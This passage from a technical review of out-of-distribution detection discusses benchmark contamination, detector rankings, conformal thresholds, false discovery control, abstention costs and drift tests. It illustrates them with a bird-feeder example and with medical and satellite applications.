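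$$\mathrm{FPR95}_{\text{measured}} = 0.95\,c + (1-c)\,\mathrm{FPR95}_{\text{true}}, \qquad \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5\,c + (1-c)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}}$$

The table gives the shares that Bitterwolf and colleagues found, with the scores these formulas imply for a perfect detector.

| OOD set | Images with familiar classes | FPR95 of a perfect detector | AUROC of a perfect detector |
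|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 57% | 0.70 |
| Species | 57.0% | 54% | 0.72 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 40% | 0.79 |
| Galil and colleagues' set | 38.2% | 36% | 0.81 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24% | 0.87 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5% | 0.98 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2% | 0.99 |

These limits are approximate, because a detector may overlook a small object in the background, but the distortion is large in practice. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the familiar images from their Species sample, a vision transformer's FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with confidence as the score and by 33.2 points with Mahalanobis distance. The uncleaned set had therefore made the advantage of Mahalanobis distance look smaller than it was.

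Contamination also affects the evidence that more accurate classifiers are better detectors. Vaze and colleagues used SSB-hard and an easier companion set in which 53.4% of images contained familiar classes. The table includes the set used by Galil and colleagues. A more accurate classifier is more likely to recognise a familiar object, such as a stray orange, in an image labelled out-of-distribution and be penalised for it, so contamination probably weakened the correlations that both studies found.

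Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO as a replacement, with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked each image and dropped every doubtful case. They recommend reporting results for each class, because averages hide total failures. The detector with the best average result, a vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance, accepted as in-distribution 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which resemble ImageNet's sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which resemble its bagels. The images contain enough information to tell the seals apart, since a similar network trained on ImageNet-21k, which has a class for fur seals, labelled 92% of them correctly.

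Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested simple synthetic images. A ConvNeXt using Mahalanobis distance accepted every plain black, white or grey image as in-distribution, with or without extra pretraining. A bird feeder camera with a covered lens could produce such images, and the group can easily make some to test its own detector.

### Detecting the source instead of the class

A detector can also separate two datasets by differences unrelated to class. Shrinking a large photograph to the size of a CIFAR image can leave visible artefacts, and a detector that responds to them will score well without telling any objects apart. OpenOOD excludes two resized datasets for this reason. Where possible, it also includes near-OOD data from the same source as the ID data. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from one larger collection of small images.

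The bird group could make this mistake by taking its test pictures of bats from a wildlife website. A detector might then separate the bat pictures from the feeder pictures by sharpness or compression. To check, the group could also score pictures of pigeons from the same website. If the pigeons score as high as the bats, the detector is probably responding to the source.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by taking OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues re-examined these and found that 962 did contain an ImageNet class and 980 were too unclear to label. The remaining 655 showed something identifiable from outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled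 an electric ray.

Detectors do badly on these images. The best FPR95 for a classifier trained on ImageNet labels was 64.4%, from a linear probe on a frozen DINOv3 encoder with 7 billion weights. For EVA-02, another strong network, the best FPR95 was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO.

Removing the difference in source may explain part of this difficulty, but selection probably explains much of it. Human labellers had already mistaken these images for ImageNet classes, and more than half show a close relative of the class they were mistaken for. ImageNet's training images went through a similar labelling process, so classifiers may have learned some of the same mistakes. The benchmark therefore measures performance on look-alikes well, but it is a poor guide to how often a classifier would mistake a bat for a bird. With only 655 images, an FPR95 near 64% also has a margin of error of almost four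 points.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a fault in the reference data used to fit the detector. A class that counts as OOD in the test can remain in this data, where it forms its own cluster. The detector may then score that class as more familiar than the real ID classes.

### Rankings that change with the dataset

A clean benchmark still measures performance only on the datasets it contains. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, using one network design throughout. One detector, ODIN, modifies the confidence score by applying a temperature and slightly altering each input. The table shows the number of dataset pairs on which one score had a higher AUROC than another. For the last column, the settings for ODIN and Mahalanobis distance could be chosen using OOD images.

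| Comparison | All training images | 10% of training images | 10%, tuned on OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats confidence | 14 | 13 | 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats confidence | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 | 3 | 6 |

Mahalanobis distance looks like the best choice with all the training images, but with a tenth of them it loses to ODIN on 13 pairs, probably because a covariance matrix is hard to estimate from little data. The bird group has a few thousand pictures, so it should be wary of results from large reference sets. When data were scarce, both methods also did better against confidence if they were tuned on OOD images, so a paper that tunes only its own method gives it an unfair advantage.

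Tajwar and colleagues constructed two toy examples with points on a plane. In the first, the OOD points lie far from both the ID points and the boundary between the two classes. A linear classifier is more confident about them than about any ID point, so confidence has an AUROC of 0, while distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 1. In the second, the OOD points lie near the boundary, close to a few stray ID points, and confidence has an AUROC of 1 while distance has an AUROC of 0.325. Both methods classify the ID points perfectly in both examples, so comparing ID accuracy does not help in choosing between the scores.

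Large benchmarks show similar reversals. In OpenOOD's tests, nearest neighbours had a higher near-OOD AUROC than confidence on CIFAR-10 (0.906 against 0.880) but a lower one on ImageNet (0.711 against 0.760). Rotation prediction beat confidence on CIFAR-10, where it scored 0.927, but trailed it on CIFAR-100 (0.764 against 0.803). *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) reports that nearest neighbours averaged 0.836 with one transformer trained on ImageNet and 0.448, worse than chance, with another.

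Detection results also depend on which images count as in-distribution. When OpenOOD added corrupted, restyled and re-collected images of the ImageNet classes to the in-distribution set, the AUROC of confidence for near-OOD detection fell from 0.760 to 0.608.

### When the encoder already knows the "unseen" classes

OpenOOD found that a linear probe on DINOv2 beat a supervised network of the same size at every kind of OOD detection it tested. But the pretraining data may have included many of the supposedly unseen classes, as it may have for Barkley and colleagues' label-free results with DINOv3. These tests measure whether an encoder places an image far from the reference data, but not whether it would do so for something absent from its pretraining.

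Two studies tested whether exposure to the OOD classes inflates the results and reached different answers. Li and colleagues compared 54 ImageNet models, using confidence as the score and ImageNet-OOD as the unfamiliar data. Models pretrained on ImageNet-21k had a much higher AUROC than others of nearly equal accuracy. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21k, so those models had probably trained on the test images.

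Bitterwolf and colleagues compared a vision transformer with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. If pretraining helped mainly by exposing the model to a class, it should help most with the NINCO classes that also appear in ImageNet-21k. They saw no substantial difference between those classes and the rest, which suggests that broad pretraining improves detection generally. This result is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding, because most NINCO images come from other collections. Training on the test images themselves may help a lot, even if training on other images of the same classes helps only a little. Li and colleagues' comparison can't establish this benefit, though, since the models with ImageNet-21k pretraining also learned from more varied data.

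A cleaner experiment would pretrain two otherwise identical encoders, one with the OOD classes and one without. Neither study did this, and it would be very expensive for an encoder like DINOv3.

New images offer a partial solution. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) contains photographs of 3.1 million objects, such as nuts, grains and pieces of glass, falling through an industrial sorting machine. In one task, the reference images show 12 kinds of wheat, and the near-OOD images show 375 other classes of object. An encoder pretrained before the dataset's release can't have learned from these images, although it may well have learned from other pictures of wheat. This protection will weaken as later encoders are pretrained on the dataset. The machine photographs everything against the same blue background, so a detector also can't use differences in image source to separate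 the two sets.

The encoder's exposure to bats isn't necessarily a problem for the bird group. It applies equally to the bats in the group's garden and those in a benchmark, so a test with bats gives a fair idea of how well the system will detect the ones in the garden.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues make a more basic criticism, which would apply even to a perfect benchmark. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input $x$ is one of them:

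$$\frac{P(\mathrm{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\mathrm{ID}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_{\mathrm{OOD}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ID}}(x)}$$

Common out-of-distribution detectors use distance scores, which measure whether an input's features are unusual, or confidence scores, which measure whether its label is unclear. Li and colleagues argue that neither type of score measures whether the input came from another distribution.

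Distance scores fail when ID and OOD inputs have the same features, as cats and dogs did in a small network that Li and colleagues trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The network classified 95% of images from those three classes correctly, but Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. To measure this problem in four ImageNet networks, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that separates ID from OOD features using labelled examples of both. A real detector has no labelled OOD examples. The oracle still made errors on the harder datasets. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible, which is slightly too strong because the oracle is linear and a curved boundary might separate the features better.

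Even when the features contain the difference between ID and OOD inputs, a distance score may not give it enough weight. Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD features and kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever worked best. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average, and in the vision transformers it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But choosing the directions requires the OOD data, and directions that helped with one dataset harmed detection on others.

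A network can be unsure about a familiar image and confident about an unfamiliar one. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so the right label is unclear even though the image is familiar. Confidence and similar scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also often confident about pictures of striped textures, and detection of those was close to chance.

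Li and colleagues report the same problem in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. At the usual threshold, it accepted about 95% of examples from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. This example is less convincing because SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so a detector should accept its inputs under the full-spectrum convention.

As the criticism shows, these scores have no general guarantee, but they can still be useful. Nobody can compute $p_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ without knowing which out-of-distribution inputs will appear, so every detector has to use a substitute. Fort and colleagues' fine-tuned transformers used one to separate CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC above 0.95.

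### Remedies that help only in part

One proposed remedy is to score inputs by how much several models disagree. Li and colleagues object that disagreement reflects a shortage of ID data. With unlimited pictures of birds, the models would agree, but bats would still be OOD. They fitted a distribution over linear classifiers on frozen features, and detection did get worse as the training set grew. The argument is weaker for ensembles of whole networks, because even unlimited pictures of birds don't determine what a flexible network does with a bat. But Vahidi and colleagues' ensemble of ten encoders was no better than one encoder at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

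Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be uncertain about a collection of OOD examples. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ID}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{out}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $u$ gives every class the same probability, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. In OpenOOD's tests this raised near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 to 0.883, compared with 0.803 for ordinary confidence, but the training outliers resembled one of the test sets. Li and colleagues found that it improved detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. It also cut accuracy on shifted images of familiar classes by more than ten points. A bird classifier trained this way might detect more bats but misread more pigeons through a wet lens.

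Adding a class for "anything else" has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network classified bottles and cans as "anything else", but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups or skyscrapers.

Modelling the ID data more accurately doesn't guarantee better detection. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar ones have mean 2 and the same variance. A model with the correct mean flags inputs far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A model with a mean far below 0 treats higher values as more unfamiliar, and its AUROC is 0.92. But if the unfamiliar inputs had a mean of −2 instead, that model's AUROC would be 0.08. The wrong model does better only when its error happens to be in a helpful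 direction, so the example is no reason to prefer bad models. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in real features, where detection steadily improved as they replaced an accurate covariance matrix step by step with a trivial one.

### What carries over to self-supervised encoders

Li and colleagues' argument is mainly about networks trained with labels. Their objection about missing features is weaker for the bird group's encoder, because it didn't learn only to separate a fixed list of classes. Their objection about irrelevant features may be stronger, because such an encoder can keep more detail, as Keshtmand and colleagues found. Their objection to confidence still fully applies, because the group trains its probe only on bird labels.

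On ImageNet-OOD, DINO pretraining gave mixed results compared with training on labels. With confidence as the detection score, Li and colleagues' ResNet-50 had an FPR95 of 77.4% when trained with labels and 80.4% when pretrained with DINO, while a small vision transformer had 79.7% with labels and 76.1% with DINO. Scale made a larger difference. The largest DINOv2 encoder reached 56.2% with confidence and 44.8% with the highest logit. But the oracle still had an error of more than 5% on that encoder's features, and the best practical detector did much worse than the oracle.

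CORE starts from a related diagnosis, that existing scores confuse confidence with membership of the reference distribution. It splits each representation $z$ into two perpendicular parts:

$$z = z_{\parallel} + z_{\perp}, \qquad z_{\parallel} = \frac{z^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

The vector $w$ holds the probe's weights for the predicted class. Only the part of $z$ parallel to $w$ affects that class's logit. For each class, CORE records the average direction of the perpendicular part, $z_{\perp}$, in the reference data. For a new input, it measures how closely $z_{\perp}$ follows that direction, puts this measure and an energy score on a common scale, and adds them. A bat that gets a high logit for "crow" may still have a $z_{\perp}$ that points away from the crows' average direction.

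Across five combinations of network and ID dataset, CORE had an average AUROC of 0.849, a modest gain over 0.836 for normalised Mahalanobis distance. CORE still judges inputs by whether their features are unusual, so it would miss a bat whose whole representation resembled a crow's.

### When detection can be learned at all

Learning theorists have asked whether any detection method could succeed in general. They use the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning framework, which requires that a method with enough data come close to the best possible detector with high probability. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) derive a necessary condition for detection to be learnable and use it to prove that detection cannot be learned in several settings. They add that some of the theorems' assumptions may not hold in practice.

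Suppose there are 20,000 kinds of picture, and no kind resembles any other. Half are familiar and equally common, and the other half are unfamiliar. After 1,000 reference pictures, about 90% of the familiar kinds have not yet appeared, and a detector cannot tell them from the unfamiliar kinds, so the best possible AUROC is about 0.55. After 100,000 pictures, nearly every familiar kind has appeared, and detection is almost perfect. But with a million times as many kinds, 100,000 pictures would be far too few.

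Some number of pictures is therefore enough for each version of this problem, but no single number is enough for all of them. Uniform learnability requires one sample size that works for every rule the detector might have to learn, while non-uniform learnability lets the sample size depend on the rule. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement.

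The bird group can manage with a few thousand pictures because real pictures resemble one another. A good encoder gives a pigeon in a new pose a representation close to those of other pigeons, so the detector can accept it without an example of that pose. Detection then depends on whether the encoder also places bats far from birds, which can't be determined from the reference data alone.

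## Setting a threshold and acting on flagged inputs

The bird group has chosen an encoder and an OOD score, so it can rank pictures by how unfamiliar they are. It still has to decide how high a score must be to flag a picture, and what to do with flagged pictures. It can limit false alarms using only pictures of familiar birds.

### A threshold from familiar pictures alone

The group sets aside $n$ pictures of familiar birds that played no part in building the detector, and computes their OOD scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$. A new picture with score $s$ then gets the conformal p-value

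$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

If nine of 999 held-out pictures score at least as high as the new one, $p = 10/1000 = 0.01$. A small p-value means few familiar pictures look this unusual. To flag about 5% of familiar pictures, the group flags every picture with $p \le 0.05$. With 999 held-out pictures, this means flagging every picture that scores above the 50th highest held-out score.

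The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the held-out pictures and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top 50. This holds for any encoder and any shape of score distribution. If no scores tie, the false-alarm rate falls short of the target by less than $1/(n+1)$, according to a bound in *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025).

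Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, stress that this 5% is an average over all the held-out sets the group might have collected. The group has only one, so its actual false-alarm rate may differ from 5%. The standard deviation of that rate is about 0.7 percentage points with 999 held-out pictures and about 2.2 points with 99. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that hold for a chosen share of held-out sets, such as 90%, though these can catch fewer outliers.

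### Thresholds set on training data

The threshold is better set with a held-out set than with the training pictures. The detector has already fitted the training pictures, so their scores tend to be too low. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), with a target of 10%, thresholds from training data gave false alarms on 19.4% of familiar inputs, while thresholds from held-out data gave 10.0%.

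An early medical application probably had the same problem. In *Self-supervised Out-of-distribution Detection for Cardiac CMR Segmentation*, Gonzalez and Mukhopadhyay (2021) trained networks to outline the left ventricle's blood pool in heart MRI scans, and wanted to flag scans from unfamiliar scanners. Each network also learned a self-supervised task, either matching altered copies of an image or finding edges. The loss on this task needs no human labels, so they could compute it for every new scan. Their OOD score was a weighted sum of this loss and the disagreement between several predictions, and they set the threshold to accept 95% of the training scans.

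With scans from a General Electric machine as the reference data and an ensemble of three networks, the contrastive version accepted only 5% of scans from other manufacturers' machines, compared with 91% when using confidence. But the reported detection error was 28%. Detection error is usually defined as the average of two rates: the share of unfamiliar scans accepted and the share of familiar scans flagged. By that definition, the detector must have flagged about half of the new scans from the General Electric machine ($2 \times 0.28 - 0.05 = 0.51$), although the threshold was meant to flag 5%. The training sets held only 30 patients each.

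The self-supervised task also has to suit the data. On one of the three datasets, a detector using only the edge-finding loss accepted 99% of the unfamiliar scans. A detector using only the disagreement between predictions accepted 33%, and adding the edge-finding loss raised this to 81%.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the detector will catch any bats. A detector that gave every picture a random score would meet the 5% target exactly, but it would flag only 5% of bats. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out, the number of bats the group catches depends on the score.

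A small p-value is evidence against exchangeability, which can fail without a new species. If the held-out pictures are all clear and the lenses get wet in November, for example, the false-alarm rate can rise well above 5%. Even in good weather, 5% is an average over all the birds, and the system may flag a rare species or an odd pose far more often.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains that bats hidden in the held-out set cause the opposite problem. They usually have high scores, which inflate the p-values of other bats. Suppose 30 of the 999 held-out pictures show bats, and every bat scores higher than every bird. At a target of 1%, the system flags only scores above the tenth highest, which belongs to a bat. A new bat is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 31 bats, so the system catches about 10 in 31 new bats, even though the score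 separates bats from birds perfectly.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose the feeders produce 10,000 pictures, of which 1% show bats. The detector flags 5% of the birds and 80% of the bats.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Bats | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags are correct, or about 14%. Birds outnumber bats by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the birds produces many false flags, even though the detector is working properly. If bats made up 20% of the pictures at dusk, the same detector would flag 400 birds and 1,600 bats, and 80% of its flags would be correct. AUROC and FPR95 would be the same in both cases.

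The group could instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of birds among the flagged pictures. For a batch of $m$ pictures and a chosen rate $q$, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $qk/m$, then flags the $k$ pictures with the smallest p-values. Conformal p-values depend on one another because they share a held-out set, but Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below $q$ on average over possible held-out sets.

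The procedure needs a large held-out set when bats are rare. With 999 held-out pictures, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. For 10,000 new pictures and a false discovery rate of 10%, the procedure cannot flag any of them unless at least 100 have p-values that small. To reach 100, nearly all the bats would need p-values that small.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

A target false-alarm rate doesn't reflect how much harm mistakes cause. The risk–coverage curve helps by plotting, for each threshold, the error rate among the pictures that get a label (selective risk) against the fraction of pictures that get one (coverage).

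Suppose a volunteer checks 1,000 pictures from the feeders, including the bats. When the pictures are sorted by score, the 500 most familiar contain 10 wrong labels, the next 300 contain 30, the next 100 contain 25, and the last 100 contain 60. Each wrong label in the counts is assigned a loss of 5 units, and each check by a volunteer a loss of 1.

| Coverage | Errors | Risk | Cost of errors | Cost of checks | Total cost |
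|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 125 | 12.5% | 625 | 0 | 625 |
| 90% | 65 | 7.2% | 325 | 100 | 425 |
| 80% | 40 | 5.0% | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 50% | 10 | 2.0% | 50 | 500 | 550 |

Labelling 80% of the pictures gives the lowest total cost. In general, the system should abstain when the chance of an error exceeds the cost of a check divided by the cost of an error, which is one fifth here. If an error cost 3 units, the threshold would be one third and the system should label 90% of the pictures. The group can't draw this curve from held-out bird pictures alone, because those pictures include no bats and so can't show the system's errors on them.

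The score in this example has to reflect two different risks: misreading a bird and putting a bird's name on a bat. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the best way to combine them. Measure all costs in units of one wrong label. Let $r(x)$ be the chance of a wrong label if the picture is in-distribution, $c$ the cost of abstaining on such a picture, and $d$ the extra cost of accepting an OOD picture instead of abstaining on it. The system should abstain when

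$$r(x) + d\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_{\mathrm{OOD}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ID}}(x)} > c$$

With the costs above, $c = 0.2$ and $d = 0.8$. Suppose a picture has $r(x) = 0.05$ and its appearance is ten times as probable for a bat as for a bird. In the morning, when 1% of pictures show bats, the left side is about 0.13 and the system should accept the picture. At dusk, when 20% do, it is 2.05 and the system should abstain. The best decision for the same picture and costs therefore depends on how common bats are at that time of day.

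A real system has to use an OOD score in place of the density ratio, and setting the score's weight requires some labelled failures.

### Fire, flood and landslide maps

Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues (2025), in *SHRUG-FM*, learned such a combination for satellite images. They used an encoder pretrained with the contrastive method MoCo and trained an ensemble of networks on top to map burn scars, floods and landslides. Their system uses three kinds of signal:

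- how unusual the place is compared with the pretraining data, judged by its location and by features such as elevation and land cover
- how far the image's representation lies from 64 cluster centres that summarise the pretraining data
- how uncertain the ensemble is, including how much its members disagree

A decision tree with at most three levels turns these signals into a decision to accept or abstain, so an analyst can read off the reason for each abstention. The tree learns from maps that failed, meaning those with an F1 score below 0.6 (0.5 for landslides). The table gives the share of failures among the accepted maps.

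| Task | Coverage | Combined signals | Disagreement alone | Distance to nearest cluster alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire (0.33 without abstaining) | 75% | 0.223 | 0.228 | 0.253 |
| | 50% | 0.090 | 0.137 | 0.236 |
| Flood (0.21 without abstaining) | 75% | 0.149 | 0.139 | 0.219 |
| | 50% | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.211 |
| Landslide (0.53 without abstaining) | 75% | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.510 |
| | 50% | 0.425 | 0.412 | 0.559 |

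Abstaining on half of the fire images cut the failure rate from 33% to 9%. For floods and landslides, the combination did no better than disagreement alone at these two levels of coverage. But it had the lowest area under the whole risk–coverage curve on all three tasks, and Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues base their claim of a consistent improvement on that result. The landslide results come from only 68 test images.

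After confidence failed on their cloudy images, Lehmann and colleagues suggested basing abstention on the representation instead. Here, distance in the representation space helped with fires, but for floods and landslides it worked about as well as discarding images at random. One reason may be that the distance is measured from the pretraining data, so a large value doesn't necessarily mean that the task is hard.

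### What to do with a flagged input

The simplest response is to abstain and leave the picture out. This can bias the counts, because a species that visits mostly in the rain will lose more pictures than one that prefers sunshine. In a hospital, a missing prediction can also be hard to interpret. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) presents COMPOSER, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. COMPOSER compares each patient's representation with stored examples and marks unfamiliar cases "indeterminate", which happened in roughly 20% of prediction windows for non-septic patients and 8% for septic ones. It had far fewer false alarms than an ordinary network, but it also processes its inputs differently, so the check may not account for the whole reduction. The paper leaves open how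 staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low risk score.

Sending flagged cases to a person works only if the flags are worth the person's time. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five networks to check a commercial detector of bleeding in the brain. When few or none of the five agreed with the detector, the system advised a radiologist to distrust the detector's output. The table shows how the benefit depends on the share of patients with a bleed, assuming the radiologist corrects every flagged error.

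| Detector's output | Share of patients with a bleed | Relative gain in accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% |
| | 5% | 38% | 0.14% |
| No bleed | 30% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| | 5% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

When bleeds are rare, nearly all of the detector's negative results are correct, so checking them brings little benefit. A threshold that suits an emergency department may therefore waste time in an outpatient clinic. All five networks also agreed with 138 of the detector's 592 errors, and a system that relies on disagreement can't flag those 138. Fang and colleagues tested the system on 2,919 existing scans, not with radiologists at work.

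A fallback model or test is most useful when it draws on different information. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), COMPOSER raises an alarm at once if its risk score is high. If the score is borderline, a language model extracts symptoms from the doctors' notes, and the system raises an alarm only if these point to sepsis. In 754 visits to two emergency departments in 2024, 58.2% of the combined system's alarms were correct, compared with 25.1% for COMPOSER alone, and both caught 70.8% of sepsis cases. On earlier patients, the language model did badly on its own, so a fallback needn't be the better model overall. The trigger here was a borderline score, which doesn't necessarily mean that the patient is unfamiliar to the model. Barkley and colleagues' check could trigger a fallback for unfamiliar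 inputs by sending unusual requests to another system before a language model answers.

Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, used a laboratory test as the fallback. Their model, EAGLE, predicts from microscope slides whether a lung tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. Very low scores count as negative and very high scores as positive, and samples with scores in between get a rapid genetic test. They chose the thresholds on 374 earlier samples. The strictest pair would have avoided 25% of the rapid tests on those samples and the loosest 43%, with results no less reliable than those of the rapid test alone.

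They then ran a silent trial, in which a model processes new patients' data but clinicians don't see its predictions (*STEP*, 2026). EAGLE separated tumours with and without the mutation with an AUROC of 0.890. *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction* reports an AUROC of 0.83 in an outside test on 1,759 patients. About 40% of the slides in that test came from tumours that had spread, on which EAGLE was already known to do worse. A hospital with a different mix of samples should check the thresholds again.

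### Learning from flagged inputs

Each picture that a volunteer checks also provides a label, which can improve the detector. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a stream of medical images in which physicians could review 5%. The method selects images for review that score just on the familiar side of an estimated boundary, since these may be OOD images that the detector would otherwise accept. It stores the representations of the reviewed images and adjusts each later score according to whether the new image is more similar to a confirmed ID image or a confirmed OOD one.

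Average FPR95 fell from 72.6% to 60.3%, and AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.819. Nearly all the improvement in FPR95 came from two of the four datasets. Choosing the images at random and reusing their labels in the same way gave an FPR95 of 62.5%, so the labels mattered more than how the images were chosen. The labels came from the benchmarks rather than from real physicians, who would make some mistakes.

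Letting the detector learn from its own decisions is riskier. If it accepts a bat as a bird and adds the bat to its reference data, the next bat looks more familiar. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* tested this with 1% OOD inputs arriving in bursts, and AUROC fell in all 96 settings, by up to 0.41. Classifiers that adapt to new conditions have a related problem, because many adapt by increasing their confidence on the incoming data, which pushes unknown objects towards known classes. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) therefore first separates the inputs that seem to belong to unknown classes and trains the classifier to be less certain about them. This helps only to the extent that the inputs are separated correctly.

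### Testing a batch for drift

A detector for single pictures can miss a gradual change that affects all of them slightly. The group can look for this drift by comparing a whole week's pictures with the reference data. The simplest check is to count flags. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms, 1,000 familiar pictures should produce about 50. The standard deviation of that count would be about 7 if the false-alarm rate were exactly 5%, but it is about 10 if the threshold came from 999 held-out pictures. Seventy flags are therefore weaker evidence of drift than a standard deviation of 7 would suggest.

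Standard methods for pooling p-values can raise too many false alarms for the same reason. Bates and colleagues prove that Fisher's test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, raises a false alarm about 20.5% of the time instead of 5% when the held-out set is large and the batch is three times its size.

More sensitive tests compare the representations directly. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, used the maximum mean discrepancy,

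$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}[\kappa(u,u')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(z,u)]$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are representations of reference images, $u$ and $u'$ are representations of new ones, and $\kappa$ measures similarity. The value is near zero if images from different sets are as similar as images from the same set. To judge whether a value is unusually large, the test shuffles the images between the two sets many times and recomputes it.

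They compared this with a test on the classifier's output probabilities, using X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. The output test was better at detecting changes in how common a disease was, but it detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients. Self-supervised encoders detected 85% of those changes with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. Encoders trained with labels missed some of the milder changes. Keshtmand and colleagues had found that the extra detail in a self-supervised representation could make a single near-OOD image harder to detect. The same detail can help with a batch, because averaging over hundreds of images reveals small differences. An encoder trained without labels on ordinary photographs worked well even on medical images, which is encouraging for groups that use a downloaded encoder.

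The right response depends on the kind of drift. If pigeons have become more common, the group can adjust the class probabilities, but doing so when a wet lens caused the drift could make calibration worse. Roschewitz and colleagues combined both tests to tell these cases apart. With 500 new images, they correctly identified 85% of changes in disease frequency and, for X-rays and retinal photographs, more than 80% of changes in equipment or image source at every level of shift.

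To estimate how many bats the detector missed, a volunteer has to label a large random sample of the accepted pictures. In the earlier example, 20 bats remained among 9,425 accepted pictures, so a sample of 300 would contain fewer than one bat on average. Checking the flagged pictures doesn't reveal how many bats were missed. Drift tests don't measure accuracy, and they will rarely react to one bat among thousands of birds.
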